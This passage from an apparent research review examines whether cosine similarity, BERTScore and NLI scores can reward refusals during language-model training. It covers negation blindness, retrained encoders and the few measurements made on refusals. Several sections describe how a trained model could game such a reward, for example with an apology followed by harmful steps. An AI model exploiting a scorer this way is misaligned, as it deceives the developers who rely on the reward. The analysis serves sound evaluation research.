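| Llama 3, 70 billion | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Mistral, 12 billion | 9.4% | 11.8% |
| Mistral, 22 billion | 4.4% | 18.8% |
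| Mistral, 123 billion | 1.9% | 10.4% |

Model size and robustness to negation had a rank correlation of 0.867, averaged over the languages and both datasets, where 1 would mean that every larger model did better. The trend was much clearer on FEVER, whose premises are longer and more explicit than photo captions.

Vrabcová and colleagues also measured polarity blindness directly, by counting how often a model gave opposite answers to a hypothesis and its negation. The share ranged from 38% for the smallest Qwen model on one dataset to 95% for the largest Llama model on another, and it also rose with model size (rank correlation 0.866). The tested models all date from 2024, so current ones probably do better. The researchers removed all neutral pairs because negation doesn't affect them uniformly, so the results don't show how well models recognise neutrality.

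A model can also get a negated question wrong because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, ruled this out by looking at cases where the model answered the positive question correctly. Even then, models often failed to recognize that the negated question called for a different answer.

Results on contradictions in general look worse, but they need careful reading. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) tested 18 general language models with up to 9 billion parameters on relational puzzles. For example, given "Alice is married to Bob", a model should recognise "Alice is married to Alice" as a contradiction. Twelve of the 18 models recognised fewer than 1% of the contradictions.

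Five of those twelve also got few or none of the entailments right, so their failure wasn't specific to contradictions. The other seven recognised between 83% and nearly 100% of entailments, which does show a bias towards "entailment". Only two of the 18 recognised more than half of the contradictions, and one of these, a Llama model, did so by labelling nearly everything a contradiction, getting less than 5% of the entailments right.

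Some of the test's labels are doubtful as well. In the test, "A is next to C" counts as contradicting "A is next to B" and "B is next to C", but France, Belgium and Germany all border one another. The usual label would be neutral, which isn't an option in the test. None of these puzzles contains the word "not", so they provide little evidence about negation itself.

Yuan and Vlachos mainly wanted to know whether a known technique, adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations, could correct the bias. When they applied it only to the contradictions that a small Llama model had misclassified, accuracy on those rose to 100%. When they applied it to entailments, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model classified most of them as contradictions. A developer who checked only that an NLI reward gave bad answers low scores could similarly miss that it gave good answers low scores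 too.

A model can represent negation and still fail to use it correctly. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) studied six open language models as they translated between English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. A direction extracted from a model's activations in one language could add or remove negation in the others, and in each model a single feature was enough to control polarity across languages. These models evidently represent negation in a form that affects what they write, but translating a "not" is easier than working out what follows from it.

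### Entailment scores against BERTScore

The strongest case for NLI comes from tests that separate meaning from wording. Chen and Eger paired each reference with a paraphrase and with a copy containing one error, and counted how often a metric scored the paraphrase higher. For "Emerging economies will remain weak", the paraphrase was "Emerging markets will remain weak" and the copy with the error was "Emerging economies won't remain weak". Other errors included changed names, numbers or pronouns, added or dropped words, and mistakes in spelling or grammar.

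The table compares two NLI metrics with BERTScore and BARTScore, which is based on the probability a language model assigns to one text given the other. The last column gives each metric's correlation with human ratings of individual translations.

| Metric | Paraphrase preferred, all edits | Paraphrase preferred, meaning-changing edits only | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 65.3% | 60.9% | 0.620 |
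| BARTScore (F1 version) | 78.4% | 77.8% | 0.593 |
| NLI metric based on RoBERTa | 85.0% | 92.1% | 0.451 |
| NLI metric based on DeBERTa | 86.6% | 92.3% | 0.439 |

On negation, the NLI metrics were right more than 90% of the time. In one example, the reference sentence was that the choice of US president is critically important for Mexicans. COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, scored a paraphrase at 1.067 and a version with "not" added at 1.086, while the RoBERTa-based NLI metric scored them at 0.974 and 0.044.

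This advantage doesn't seem to depend on easy paraphrases. Chen and Eger used two sets of paraphrases, one worded much less like the references. Every metric did worse on that set, but the NLI metrics dropped least, by only about two percentage points. When the cases each metric got right were compared with those it got wrong, shared wording also affected the NLI metrics least. The hard triplets showed that sentence encoders usually fail under these conditions.

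The weaker match with human ratings also matters. People judge translations by degree, and two imperfect translations may both fail to entail the reference but differ considerably in quality. Chen and Eger suspect that the training data are partly responsible, since typical NLI pairs contain many artificial sentences, such as ones about a girl playing the piano.

Combining the two kinds of metric kept most of the benefits of both. Chen and Eger rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and took

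C = w · N + (1 − w) · M

where N is the NLI score, M is the other metric and w is the weight on NLI. With w = 0.2, BERTScore's accuracy on the edited texts rose by about 24% and its correlation with human ratings by about 4%. Averaged over all the metrics they tried for translation, weights of 0.2 to 0.3 improved robustness by 14% to 16% and agreement with people by 5% to 6%. For summaries the best weight was 0.8, and both measures improved by about 25% to 30%.

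One of their examples shows why such a small weight can be enough. BERTScore gave 0.980 to a paraphrase and 0.982 to a wrong version that changed only the pronoun for George W. Bush, while the NLI metric gave them 0.951 and 0.000. If rescaling multiplied BERTScore's differences by five, the wrong version would lead by 0.01 on BERTScore, or 0.008 after weighting by 0.8. The paraphrase would lead by 0.19 on the NLI part after weighting. BERTScore's differences are so small that a confident NLI prediction determines the ranking almost entirely, and BERTScore determines it only when the NLI scores are about equal.

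### A refusal need not contradict an answer

A statement such as "Emerging economies will remain weak" and its negation can't both be true. But "I can't help with that" doesn't contradict a list of steps for opening a cabinet, because the first describes what the speaker will do and the second gives instructions. "Neutral" is therefore a defensible label for the pair, even though one response declines the request and the other fulfils it.

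The filing-cabinet answers show how this affects a reward. The labels below are what a careful reader might choose with the reference refusal as the premise. They are not model output.

| Answer | Defensible label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike compliance | Contradiction | "I can explain" conflicts with "I can't explain" |
| Apologetic compliance | Neutral | "I shouldn't explain" is compatible with "I can't explain", and instructions are neither true nor false |
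| Steps alone, with no opening | Neutral | Nothing in the steps concerns what the speaker can do |
| Reworded refusal | Neutral | "That request" could be any request, and the reference doesn't mention a locksmith |

An NLI reward would probably catch the look-alike compliance, which fooled the invented "inverted scorer" in the introduction. But if the other three answers all count as neutral, each of the five formulas gives them the same reward. The model being trained would then get the same reward for apologising and then explaining as for declining in new words. Some readers would label the answers differently, since the apologetic compliance arguably contradicts "I can't explain" by going on to explain, and a lenient reader might accept that the two refusals entail each other. Real NLI models also output probabilities, so exact ties are unlikely, but ordinary NLI training doesn't teach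 a model to score one neutral text above another.

Negation words make the outcome less predictable, since standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs that contain them. Adding BERTScore wouldn't reliably break ties correctly either. When the NLI scores are equal, the combined metric would depend on the wording, which favours the apologetic compliance over the reworded refusal.

Neutral labels are common when NLI models compare answers to open questions. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had four language models answer 11,515 questions from Reddit and compared each answer with a machine-written summary of people's replies. The average cosine similarity was above 0.99 for every model, but an NLI model trained on MultiNLI labelled 86% to 90% of the answers neutral, 3% to 9% entailed and 4% to 7% contradictory.

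The encoder Krishnappa and colleagues used, an averaged RoBERTa model, seems to give high scores to almost anything on the topic. They read the high cosines as a sign that the models had paraphrased the human replies, but their examples suggest otherwise. Asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, one model named the disappearance of Amelia Earhart. The summary didn't mention it, so "neutral" described the pair better than "paraphrase", yet the cosine was 0.9952. A bare list of office words such as "meeting" and "deadline" scored 0.9795 against a sentence describing people's replies about workplace vocabulary.

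The form of the references partly explains why so many labels are neutral. Many references describe a discussion ("Replies highlighted varied preferences"), and an answer to the question rarely follows from a description of what others said. The researchers also removed answers containing phrases such as "as an AI" or "I don't have", so the results don't show how the NLI model would label refusals. They do show a practical risk for a reward based on e. If nine out of ten acceptable answers are neutral to the reference, most of them receive a reward near zero, which provides little training signal.

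Long answers are also a problem for NLI models, which learn mostly from single sentences. Splitting the texts into sentences doesn't always help. On Chen and Eger's edited summaries, the same NLI model was right 53% of the time when used to compare texts sentence by sentence and 72% of the time when it read them whole.

A developer could avoid the mismatch by changing what the NLI model compares. The premise would describe the exchange, including the request and the answer, and the hypothesis would be "The assistant declined the request". This is a statement of fact, true for the reworded refusal and false for the apologetic compliance, so both would have a definite label. The NLI model would then act as a refusal classifier, and the reward would no longer use the reference answer.

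## Can the scorers be repaired?

Attempts to repair a scorer also help show what was wrong with it. If a new formula applied to the same embeddings makes the score respond to "not", the embeddings must already have contained information about negation. If retraining the whole encoder fixes the score, that shows only that polarity is fairly easy to learn, because the training may have added the information.

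### Retraining on negated sentences

The MATCHA metric and the encoders that Blair and colleagues retrained on hard triplets learned from many kinds of reversal. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) concentrated on negation in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*. Their dataset, CANNOT, starts from pairs of contradictory sentences. Most of these pairs (14,970) match a claim from Wikipedia with a false version of it. The researchers kept only pairs with a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.55 and lengths within three words of each other. Another 2,110 pairs match a sentence from an online review with a program's negation of it, and 271 come from two NLI test sets. A paraphrasing model then restated each reference sentence to make equivalent pairs. With every pair included in both orders, CANNOT has 68,780 pairs, half contradictory and half equivalent.

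The negation program works on verbs. It parses a sentence and looks for a negation. If there is one, the program removes it and adjusts the verb, so "I didn't know what to do" becomes "I knew what to do". Otherwise it negates the auxiliary verb or adds a form of "do", which turns "I enjoyed it so much" into "I did not enjoy it so much". Cao used the same program to negate sentences from the STS Benchmark.

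Anschütz, Lozano and Groh labelled contradictions 0 and restatements 1. They added 9,264 translations with human quality ratings, so that the models would still detect other errors, and trained two models on the mixture. NegMPNet is the sentence encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 after one pass through the data. NegBLEURT is a retrained version of BLEURT, a metric that takes the reference and the candidate together as input and predicts a quality score.

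They tested both encoders on DEMETR, which compares a metric's score for a translation with its score for a damaged copy. Sensitivity is the drop in score, expressed as a ratio. It is 0 if the damage does not change the score, and about 1 for both if an unrelated text replaces the translation.

| Damage to the translation | Original encoder | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 0.98 | 1.03 |
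| Negation | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Name replaced | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Number replaced | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Retraining increased the amount a negation lowers the score from about a seventh of the drop caused by an unrelated text to nearly two thirds of it. But sensitivity to a changed name fell by two thirds. Anschütz and colleagues concede that the retrained model, NegMPNet, misses most other kinds of error and needs more work before it is used directly as an evaluation metric.

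They think the improvement on opposites shows that the encoder learned more than to detect the word "not". However, the training data already included opposites, because the false Wikipedia claims often replace a word with its opposite. When the researchers trained NegBLEURT without those claims, its sensitivity to opposites fell from 0.38 to 0.10, and its sensitivity to negation fell from 0.93 to 0.35. Those claims made up most of the data, so part of the drop may be due to having fewer examples.

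NegBLEURT is much more sensitive to negation than BLEURT-20, the standard version, though their raw scores for negation, 0.93 and 0.15, exaggerate the difference. An unrelated text scores 1.64 with NegBLEURT and 0.81 with BLEURT-20, so negation scores 57% as much as an unrelated text with NegBLEURT and 19% as much with BLEURT-20. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because NegBLEURT also started from a much smaller model.

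### The trade-off between polarity and topic

In the two-part model of the cosine, a larger polarity share *a* leaves a smaller share for topic and wording, and retrained encoders do tend to get worse at tasks that depend on topic.

Anschütz and colleagues ran NegMPNet on a standard collection of embedding tests. It averaged 57.2, compared with 58.8 for the original encoder, and they conclude that retraining did no general harm. But scores for some types of task changed much more than the average. Classification rose from 65.1 to 70.8, while retrieval fell from 43.1 to 36.1 and clustering from 43.7 to 38.5. On one test of whether Amazon reviews are positive or negative, the score rose from 67.1 to 86.1.

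Two of the largest losses were on ArguAna (46.5 to 19.5) and SciFact (65.6 to 30.8). The task in ArguAna is to find the counterargument to an argument, and in SciFact it is to find evidence that supports or refutes a claim. A text that disagrees with the query can be the right result in both, so an encoder that pushes opposites apart should do worse on them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the score on a set of financial questions also fell, from 50.0 to 26.9.

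Some of the damage comes from training for too long. Petcu and colleagues trained another encoder, multi-qa-mpnet-base, on NevIR's pairs of near-identical documents. They tracked its performance on ordinary web search using mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct result.

| Passes through the training data | NevIR, both queries right | Ordinary search |
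|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.35 |
| 6 | 51% | 0.17 |
| 20 | 52% | 0.06 |

The last fourteen training passes added one percentage point on NevIR but removed most of the encoder's remaining search ability. van den Elsen and colleagues examined the same encoder after similar training and found that it had stopped matching exact terms. For one query, it gave higher scores to documents about other well-known people. They then chose the stopping point by the average of the NevIR and ordinary search scores instead of NevIR alone. The encoder's ordinary search score rose from 0.06 to 0.20, while its NevIR accuracy fell only from 50.1% to 48.9%. For MonoT5-base, the same rule raised the ordinary search score from 0.16 to 0.30 without lowering NevIR accuracy.

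*Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) reports a milder trade-off. Retraining raised the AUROC for detecting negation to 0.980, while the share of paraphrases found among the top ten results fell from 70.4% to 65.6%. The embeddings still effectively used 247 directions, and the paper concludes that training reorganized the space without expanding it. This result is consistent with the polarity information having been present before retraining, but doesn't prove it, because the same number of directions can hold different information.

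Losing some sensitivity to topic may be acceptable in a reward for refusals. The reward compares answers to a single prompt, and most of those are already on topic, whereas a search engine has to pick one topic out of millions. The loss would matter more if the same scorer also rewarded helpful answers to harmless prompts, because the quality of those answers depends on the details.

### Reweighting the coordinates

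Cao's method leaves the encoder alone and changes how much each coordinate of the embedding counts. It uses triples of a text T, a restatement P and a negated version N. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so the margin between the restatement and the negated version is also such a sum. Coordinate k contributes

vₖ = TₖPₖ / (‖T‖ ‖P‖) − TₖNₖ / (‖T‖ ‖N‖)

A positive vₖ means that the coordinate helps to put the restatement ahead. Cao averages vₖ over all the training triples and divides by the largest average, which gives v̄ₖ. The weight of the coordinate is then

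wₖ = exp(a v̄ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a v̄ⱼ)

Here *a* is a setting that controls the strength of the reweighting, not the polarity share. With *a* = 0, every coordinate counts equally. The final step multiplies each embedding by the weights, coordinate by coordinate, and takes the cosine as usual.

In the introduction's three-number example, the embeddings are (10, 1, 0) for the reference refusal, (10, −1, 0) for the look-alike compliance and (10, 1, 4) for the reworded refusal. Topic contributes −0.070 to the margin, polarity 0.019 and style 0, for a total of −0.051. Dividing the contributions by 0.019 gives about −3.67, 1 and 0. With *a* = 1, the weights for topic, polarity and style are in the proportion 0.025 to 2.72 to 1. With these weights, the reworded refusal scores 0.56, above the look-alike compliance at −0.98.

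The example also shows the drawback of reweighting. A refusal of an unrelated request, with the embedding (0, 1, 0), had a similarity to the reference of 0.10 before reweighting and almost 1 after it.

Real embeddings have about a thousand or more coordinates, and the gains are smaller. The table gives averages for the eight encoders that Cao tested earlier. SemAntoNeg, the harder benchmark, combines negations with opposites.

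| Test | Source of the weights | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement against negated sentence | Sentences of the same kind | 77.3% | 81.9% |
| SemAntoNeg | Negated sentences from the first test | 58.6% | 61.0% |
| SemAntoNeg | 200 SemAntoNeg examples | 59.2% | 73.7% |
| SemAntoNeg | 1,000 SemAntoNeg examples | 59.2% | 75.2% |

On the first test, the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by only about one point, and a developer can avoid this loss in other tasks by using the original embeddings there. Reweighting with 200 examples also raised the average SemAntoNeg score of three encoders built on large language models from 65.1% to 77.0%.

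These gains come from information already in the embeddings, but the embeddings apparently don't store every kind of polarity in the same coordinates. Weights learned from simple negations added only 2.4 points on SemAntoNeg, and two of the eight encoders gained almost nothing. Weights learned from 200 examples of the right kind added 14.5 points.

Going from 500 to 1,000 examples made hardly any difference, so the limit is probably the method rather than the amount of data. A weight can make one coordinate count more, but it can't combine coordinates the way the linear maps fitted by Blair and colleagues can.

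A developer could compute weights for refusals directly from only two hundred triples, each containing a reference refusal, a reworded refusal and a look-alike compliance. Cao did not try this, and the weak transfer to SemAntoNeg suggests that weights learned from ordinary negated sentences would be a poor substitute.

### Amplifying the effect of "not"

*NSFL* describes a set of scoring formulas that need no training. They address a failure in which negating part of a query changes its score far too little. The paper illustrates this with BLIP, a model that compares images with text. For one image, the query "dog and giraffe" scored 0.27 and "dog but not giraffe" scored 0.26.

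To magnify such changes on NevIR, the method compares a negated query q₂ with its affirmative twin q₁. If S(q, d) is the similarity of query q to document d, the corrected score is

S′(q₂, d) = S(q₂, d) + [S(q₂, d) − S(q₁, d)] = 2S(q₂, d) − S(q₁, d)

The term in brackets is the effect of the negation, which the formula counts twice. Suppose the scores for q₁ are 0.80 for its correct document and 0.74 for the other, and the scores for q₂ are 0.78 and 0.76 for the same two documents. The negation has moved both scores in the right direction, but q₁'s document still ranks first. The corrected scores for q₂ are 0.76 and 0.78, which puts q₂'s correct document first. In general, the correction reverses the order if the negation has cut the lead of q₁'s document by more than half.

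This formula raised the share of NevIR pairs with both queries right from 25.6% to 50.8% for BGE-Large, from 19.1% to 43.8% for E5-base, and from 11.7% to 31.0% for LogiCoL-E5, an encoder already trained on logical queries. LogiCoL-E5's low starting score is another sign that skill at one kind of logical query may not help with another.

These gains are weak evidence that the formula detects polarity in the embeddings. In NevIR, the correct document order for the negated query is always the reverse of the correct order for the other query in the pair. The formula changes only the scores for q₂, so it can get a pair right only if the encoder already ranked the documents correctly for q₁. A rule that ignored q₂ and reversed the ranking for q₁ would get all of those pairs right, so it would also score at least 50.8% for BGE-Large.

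A related formula for queries of the form "A but not B" doesn't have this problem. It starts from a document's similarity to A and subtracts whatever adding B contributes. On QUEST, a benchmark of such queries over 325,000 Wikipedia documents, it raised BGE-Large's mean average precision from 0.050 to 0.075 (1 is perfect), but most of the results are still wrong.

*E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026) takes a similar approach. It extracts the excluded concept from the query and subtracts each document's similarity to that concept from the document's score. This retrieved fewer unwanted documents with all four embedding models tested, but stronger penalties also removed documents the user wanted.

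For a reward, the affirmative twin could be a reference compliance c, written for the same prompt as the reference refusal y*. The reward would be

r(y) = 2 cos(f(y), f(y*)) − cos(f(y), f(c))

An answer would lose part of the credit it gets just for being on topic. The look-alike compliance should lose the most, because it closely resembles c. The apologetic compliance resembles both references, so the formula may not help much with it.

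### From inserted negations to refusals

Truong and colleagues tested how well such repairs work on other kinds of negation. They compared the original MPNet encoder with NegMPNet and their own retrained version, HedgeMPNet. The two correlation rows show agreement with the labelled similarity of sentence pairs, multiplied by 100.

| Test | Chance level | MPNet | NegMPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
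| NevIR, both queries right | 25% | 8.1% | 18.1% | 40.6% |
| ExcluIR, queries that exclude something | 50% | 69.3% | 46.8% | 73.1% |
| CANNOT, correlation | 0 | 34.9 | 69.4 | 55.7 |
| Altered biomedical statements, correlation | 0 | 16.2 | 51.3 | 47.3 |

NegMPNet did best on CANNOT, the source of its training data. It also improved on biomedical statements, so the benefit of training evidently carries over to similar edits in another field. But it remained below chance on NevIR and fell below chance on ExcluIR, where the original encoder had done fairly well.

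One plausible reason is that an exclusion query contains a negation that the correct document doesn't need to contain, and NegMPNet may have learned to treat that mismatch as disagreement. The same mismatch exists between the reference refusal, which says "can't", and the reworded refusal, which says "decline". NegMPNet might therefore penalize a refusal for avoiding the word "not".

HedgeMPNet was trained on more varied negations. GPT-3.5 negated each sentence in four ways: with "not", with words such as "no" or "never", with prefixes such as "non-", and with opposites, such as "grounded" for a plane that was flying. The training kept each original sentence close to hedged versions of it, which added words such as "reportedly". "Global warming is a hoax" then scored 0.39 against "Global warming is real", down from 0.81, while "There is no doubt that global warming is real" rose from 0.78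 to 0.85. Truong and colleagues credit the variety of the examples, because their encoder also beat NegMPNet when trained on a similar amount of data. HedgeMPNet's retrieval and clustering scores fell slightly further than NegMPNet's.

The hedges could cause problems when scoring refusals. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 a list of hedging words to insert, including "afraid", "cannot", "can't" and "wouldn't", which are all common in polite refusals. An encoder trained to place hedged sentences close to the originals might learn that these words barely change a sentence's meaning. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

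Refusals can also use verbs with a negative meaning. Petcu and colleagues classify "refuse", "deny" and "reject" as implicit negation, and "decline" belongs with them. When they sorted 225 NevIR pairs by type, 79 depended on words such as "not", 54 on prefixes or suffixes, and 44 on implicit negation. The models they tested did better on the first type than on the other two. Simple rewordings can also weaken the negation signal. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, "not a X" gave a stronger signal than "without a X", and "no X" gave the weakest.

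Training on inserted negations would cover only some of the filing-cabinet answers. The program of Anschütz and colleagues should change "I can't explain" in the reference refusal to "I can explain", which is almost exactly how the look-alike compliance begins, so a repaired encoder has a good chance of catching that answer. But a compliant answer that consists only of steps contains no reversed statement. The apologetic compliance keeps its negation ("I shouldn't explain") and then gives the steps anyway, and a dataset of single sentences that are either negated or not contains no examples of that pattern.

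None of these studies tested a repaired scorer on refusals or used one as a training reward, and no published test of either kind seems to exist for NegMPNet or NegBLEURT. Anschütz and colleagues suggest that metrics like theirs could help train models that handle negation better, but they scored only fixed texts. During training, a model would produce new texts and learn to repeat whatever scored well. NegMPNet's low sensitivity to names and numbers would then matter more than in a fixed test, because an answer could get those wrong and still score almost as well.

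## What has been measured on refusals and compliant answers

No published study seems to have measured the cosine similarity or BERTScore between a reference refusal and the refusals and compliant answers that models give to the same request. It is therefore still unclear whether these scores can be used to distinguish refusals from compliant answers. Two studies come close, but one plots embeddings of refusals and full answers without reporting similarities, and the other measures similarities between safe and unsafe answers instead.

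Other papers use cosine similarity to study refusals but don't compare answers. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), for example, compares a language model's internal vectors at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Those cosines describe how the model processes a request, so we can't use them to predict how an encoder will score a finished answer.

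### The two nearest measurements

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, studied whether GPT-3.5 refuses some kinds of users more often than others. To check their automatic labels, they embedded the model's answers to a single request with the encoder GTE-large and plotted them in two dimensions. Refusals, including some without a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", clustered separately from full answers.

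The plot shows the directions in which the embeddings vary most, so the difference between refusing and answering must have accounted for much of the variation among these responses. That is encouraging for a similarity reward. But the researchers selected the request, and full answers differ from refusals in content and length as well as polarity. The result doesn't show where a compliant answer worded like a refusal would fall on the plot.

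Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested a safety score that takes little compute, the cosine between an answer and the average embedding of many safe answers. The score closely resembles a similarity reward that uses an average of good answers as its reference. Kadadekar kept only BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe answers, and only PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt, so recognizing the topic gave little or no help. The third dataset, Aegis 2.0, is weaker evidence because language models supplied the labels and the prompts were not matched.

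The table shows AUROCs for telling safe answers from unsafe ones, with ranges across four encoders.

| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the average safe answer | 0.509–0.545 | 0.457–0.501 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Twelve surface features, such as length and punctuation | 0.561 | 0.640 | 0.615 |
| Cosine with the average safe answer minus cosine with the average unsafe answer | 0.591–0.622 | 0.670–0.738 | 0.739–0.764 |
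| Linear classifier on the embedding | 0.632–0.695 | 0.733–0.843 | 0.818–0.857 |

Plain cosine similarity did worse than a classifier that used only surface features. On 1,743 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, the encoder MiniLM scored the safe answer higher 48.3% of the time, and mpnet 40.9%. A linear classifier could extract some information about safety from the embeddings, but the average safe and unsafe embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.825 to 0.999.

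These results are about safety, and few of the safe answers were obvious refusals. At most 5.1% of them opened with a stock refusal, and removing such answers changed the AUROCs of the main scores by no more than 0.015. A formula in the paper helps to show why refusals might behave differently. If μₛ and μᵤ are the average embeddings of safe and unsafe answers, each of length 1 before averaging, the safe answers' expected lead is

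(‖μₛ‖² − μₛ · μᵤ) / ‖μₛ‖

Here ‖μₛ‖² is the average cosine between two randomly chosen safe answers, and μₛ · μᵤ is the average cosine between a safe answer and an unsafe one. Safe answers therefore score higher on average only if they resemble each other more than they resemble unsafe answers. Suppose μₛ · μᵤ is 0.42. If ‖μₛ‖² is 0.49, safe answers lead by 0.07/0.7, or 0.10. If ‖μₛ‖² is 0.36, the lead is −0.06/0.6, or −0.10.

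Safe answers can be about anything and take any form, whereas many refusals reuse a few phrases. An average refusal may therefore be a better reference than an average safe answer, at least for recognizing refusals that use those phrases.

### What refusals contain

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divide a refusal into a statement, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", and a rationale, which can be generic or specific. For a request about making counterfeit money, a generic rationale calls "this kind of behavior" illegal, while a specific one says that counterfeiting money is illegal. Only the specific rationale necessarily shares words about the topic with a compliant answer.

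In the 16-model study, Li and colleagues counted the reasons models gave for refusing and the help they offered instead. The first four rows below add up to 100%, and a refusal can also have either feature in the last two rows. The right-hand column is an inference from the definitions, since the study didn't measure word overlap.

| Content of the refusal | Share of refusals | Words shared with a compliant answer |
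|---|---|---|
| No reason | 23% | Few, unless the refusal repeats the request |
| An ethical reason, such as harm or illegality | 70% | Many if it names the requested act |
| The model's rules | 6% | Usually few |
| A lack of ability | 1% | Usually few |
| An offer to help with something else | 55% | Usually few |
| An alternative actually provided | 39% | Often many |

Older models' refusals may be easier to recognize. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while the newer Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%. A scorer that worked well on GPT-4o's short refusals could do worse on answers that discuss the request.

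Specific rationales also seem to make better training examples. Kim and Kim fine-tuned language models on different versions of the same refusals, then tested them on harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" On XSTest-Safe, one such test, a Llama model answered 39% of the prompts after training on refusal statements with rationales and 71% after training on rationales alone. It answered 80% when the rationales named the requested act and 66% when they were generic. After training on the specific rationales, the model complied with 4% and 5% of the prompts in two harmful sets, up from 2% in both with the original refusals.

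The explanations that best taught the model when to refuse share more of the topic's words with compliant answers, so a reward based on embedding similarity may be less able to distinguish the two. Kim and Kim used ordinary fine-tuning, so they did not test this.

### Four comparisons

A short stock refusal and a detailed answer should be easy to separate. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" shares only the word "I" with the look-alike compliance, which also mentions cabinets and keys, so any scorer that responds to wording or topic should give the pair a low similarity. In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023), a simple classifier based on words and short phrases recognized ChatGPT's refusals with 90.6% accuracy, relying on signs such as "cannot" and "sorry". Separating a stock refusal from a detailed answer would therefore be weak evidence that a scorer detects polarity.

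A refusal that explains itself in the topic's words is harder to score correctly. "Opening a locked filing cabinet without the key may expose private files, so I must decline" shares eight words with the look-alike compliance but only one with the stock refusal. If the stock refusal is the reference, shared wording barely raises the explained refusal's score, and the scorer has to match "must decline" with "can't help" because both refuse.

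*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) describes a similar failure in a much cruder scorer that rates an answer's harm by counting keywords. A refusal that called the requested information "harmful and illegal" got a harm score of 30, while a dangerous answer with none of the keywords would get 0.

The apologetic compliance is probably the most dangerous case because it copies nearly all of the reference refusal. Its "shouldn't" may also place it on the refusing side of any polarity direction the encoder has. A short harmful answer after a long apology is the most likely to get a high score.

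*Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) reports that a search for refusal phrases produced many false positives because models sometimes complained about a request and then complied. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) calls compliance with a disclaimer or elements of refusal a "partial refusal", although the rule used by Li and colleagues would count it as compliance. The evaluator in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) treats the presence of a refusal as only an intermediate signal and separately scores how far the answer legitimizes or enables the harm.

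Some answers have no clear polarity. "A locksmith can open a locked filing cabinet without the key, or the maker can send a new key" gives no instructions for opening the cabinet, so it doesn't fulfil the request. But it doesn't decline the request either, and it may solve the user's problem. Other answers deliver part of what the user asked for. In the 16-model study, 4% of all answers did this. A middling score for such an answer isn't evidence of polarity blindness, since the developer first has to decide what reward the answer deserves.

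### How the reference changes the problem

A developer could compare every answer with one stock refusal, with a refusal written for the prompt, or with a bank of refusals. Monitoring tools already do some of this. LangCheck, a Python library for evaluating language models, measures an answer's similarity to a single disclaimer, by default one about having no personal opinions, emotions or consciousness. WhyLabs' *langkit api* can score similarity to known refusals.

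The table gives the Jaccard overlap of five answers with each kind of reference. The stock refusal is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the bank contains both that refusal and "I must decline that request". An answer's overlap with the bank is the higher of its overlaps with the two refusals.

| Answer | Refusal written for the prompt | One stock refusal | Bank of two |
|---|---|---|---|
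| Reworded refusal | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Explained refusal | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Redirection to a locksmith | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Look-alike compliance | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Apologetic compliance | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

These figures are word overlaps, not embedding similarities, but they show whether the wording pushes each score up or down. Comparing answers with a refusal written for the prompt favours both compliant answers, because that refusal repeats the request. Comparing them with the stock refusal removes this advantage from the look-alike compliance, but the apologetic compliance still has the highest overlap. With the bank, the reworded and explained refusals rank first, the explained one only narrowly, but the redirection is not helped.

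The bank does well here partly because its second refusal happens to resemble the reworded one. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a list of stock phrases identified only 36% of the refusals in a set of 50 human-labelled answers, though it flagged no compliant answers as refusals. An encoder should match more rewordings than an exact search, but a bank still needs to cover the ways models actually refuse.

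The score also depends on how the comparisons with the bank's refusals are combined. Using the highest cosine lets an answer score well by resembling any one refusal. Averaging the cosines ranks answers the same way as comparing each answer with the bank's average vector, if every embedding has length 1. Unusual refusals then have little influence.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, use an averaged refusal vector to stop models from refusing harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process. They start with 30 phrases, including "I cannot", "I apologize" and "It is illegal". For each phrase, they average the vectors that the language model assigns to its tokens before its first layer, then average the results over all phrases. When the model begins to answer a prompt, they compute

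Δ = cos(h₁, h_ref) − cos(h₁, h_prompt)

where h₁ is the model's final-layer vector for the first generated token, h_ref is the refusal vector and h_prompt is the average of the prompt's input vectors. If Δ exceeds a threshold, the method weakens parts of the model that seem to cause needless refusals.

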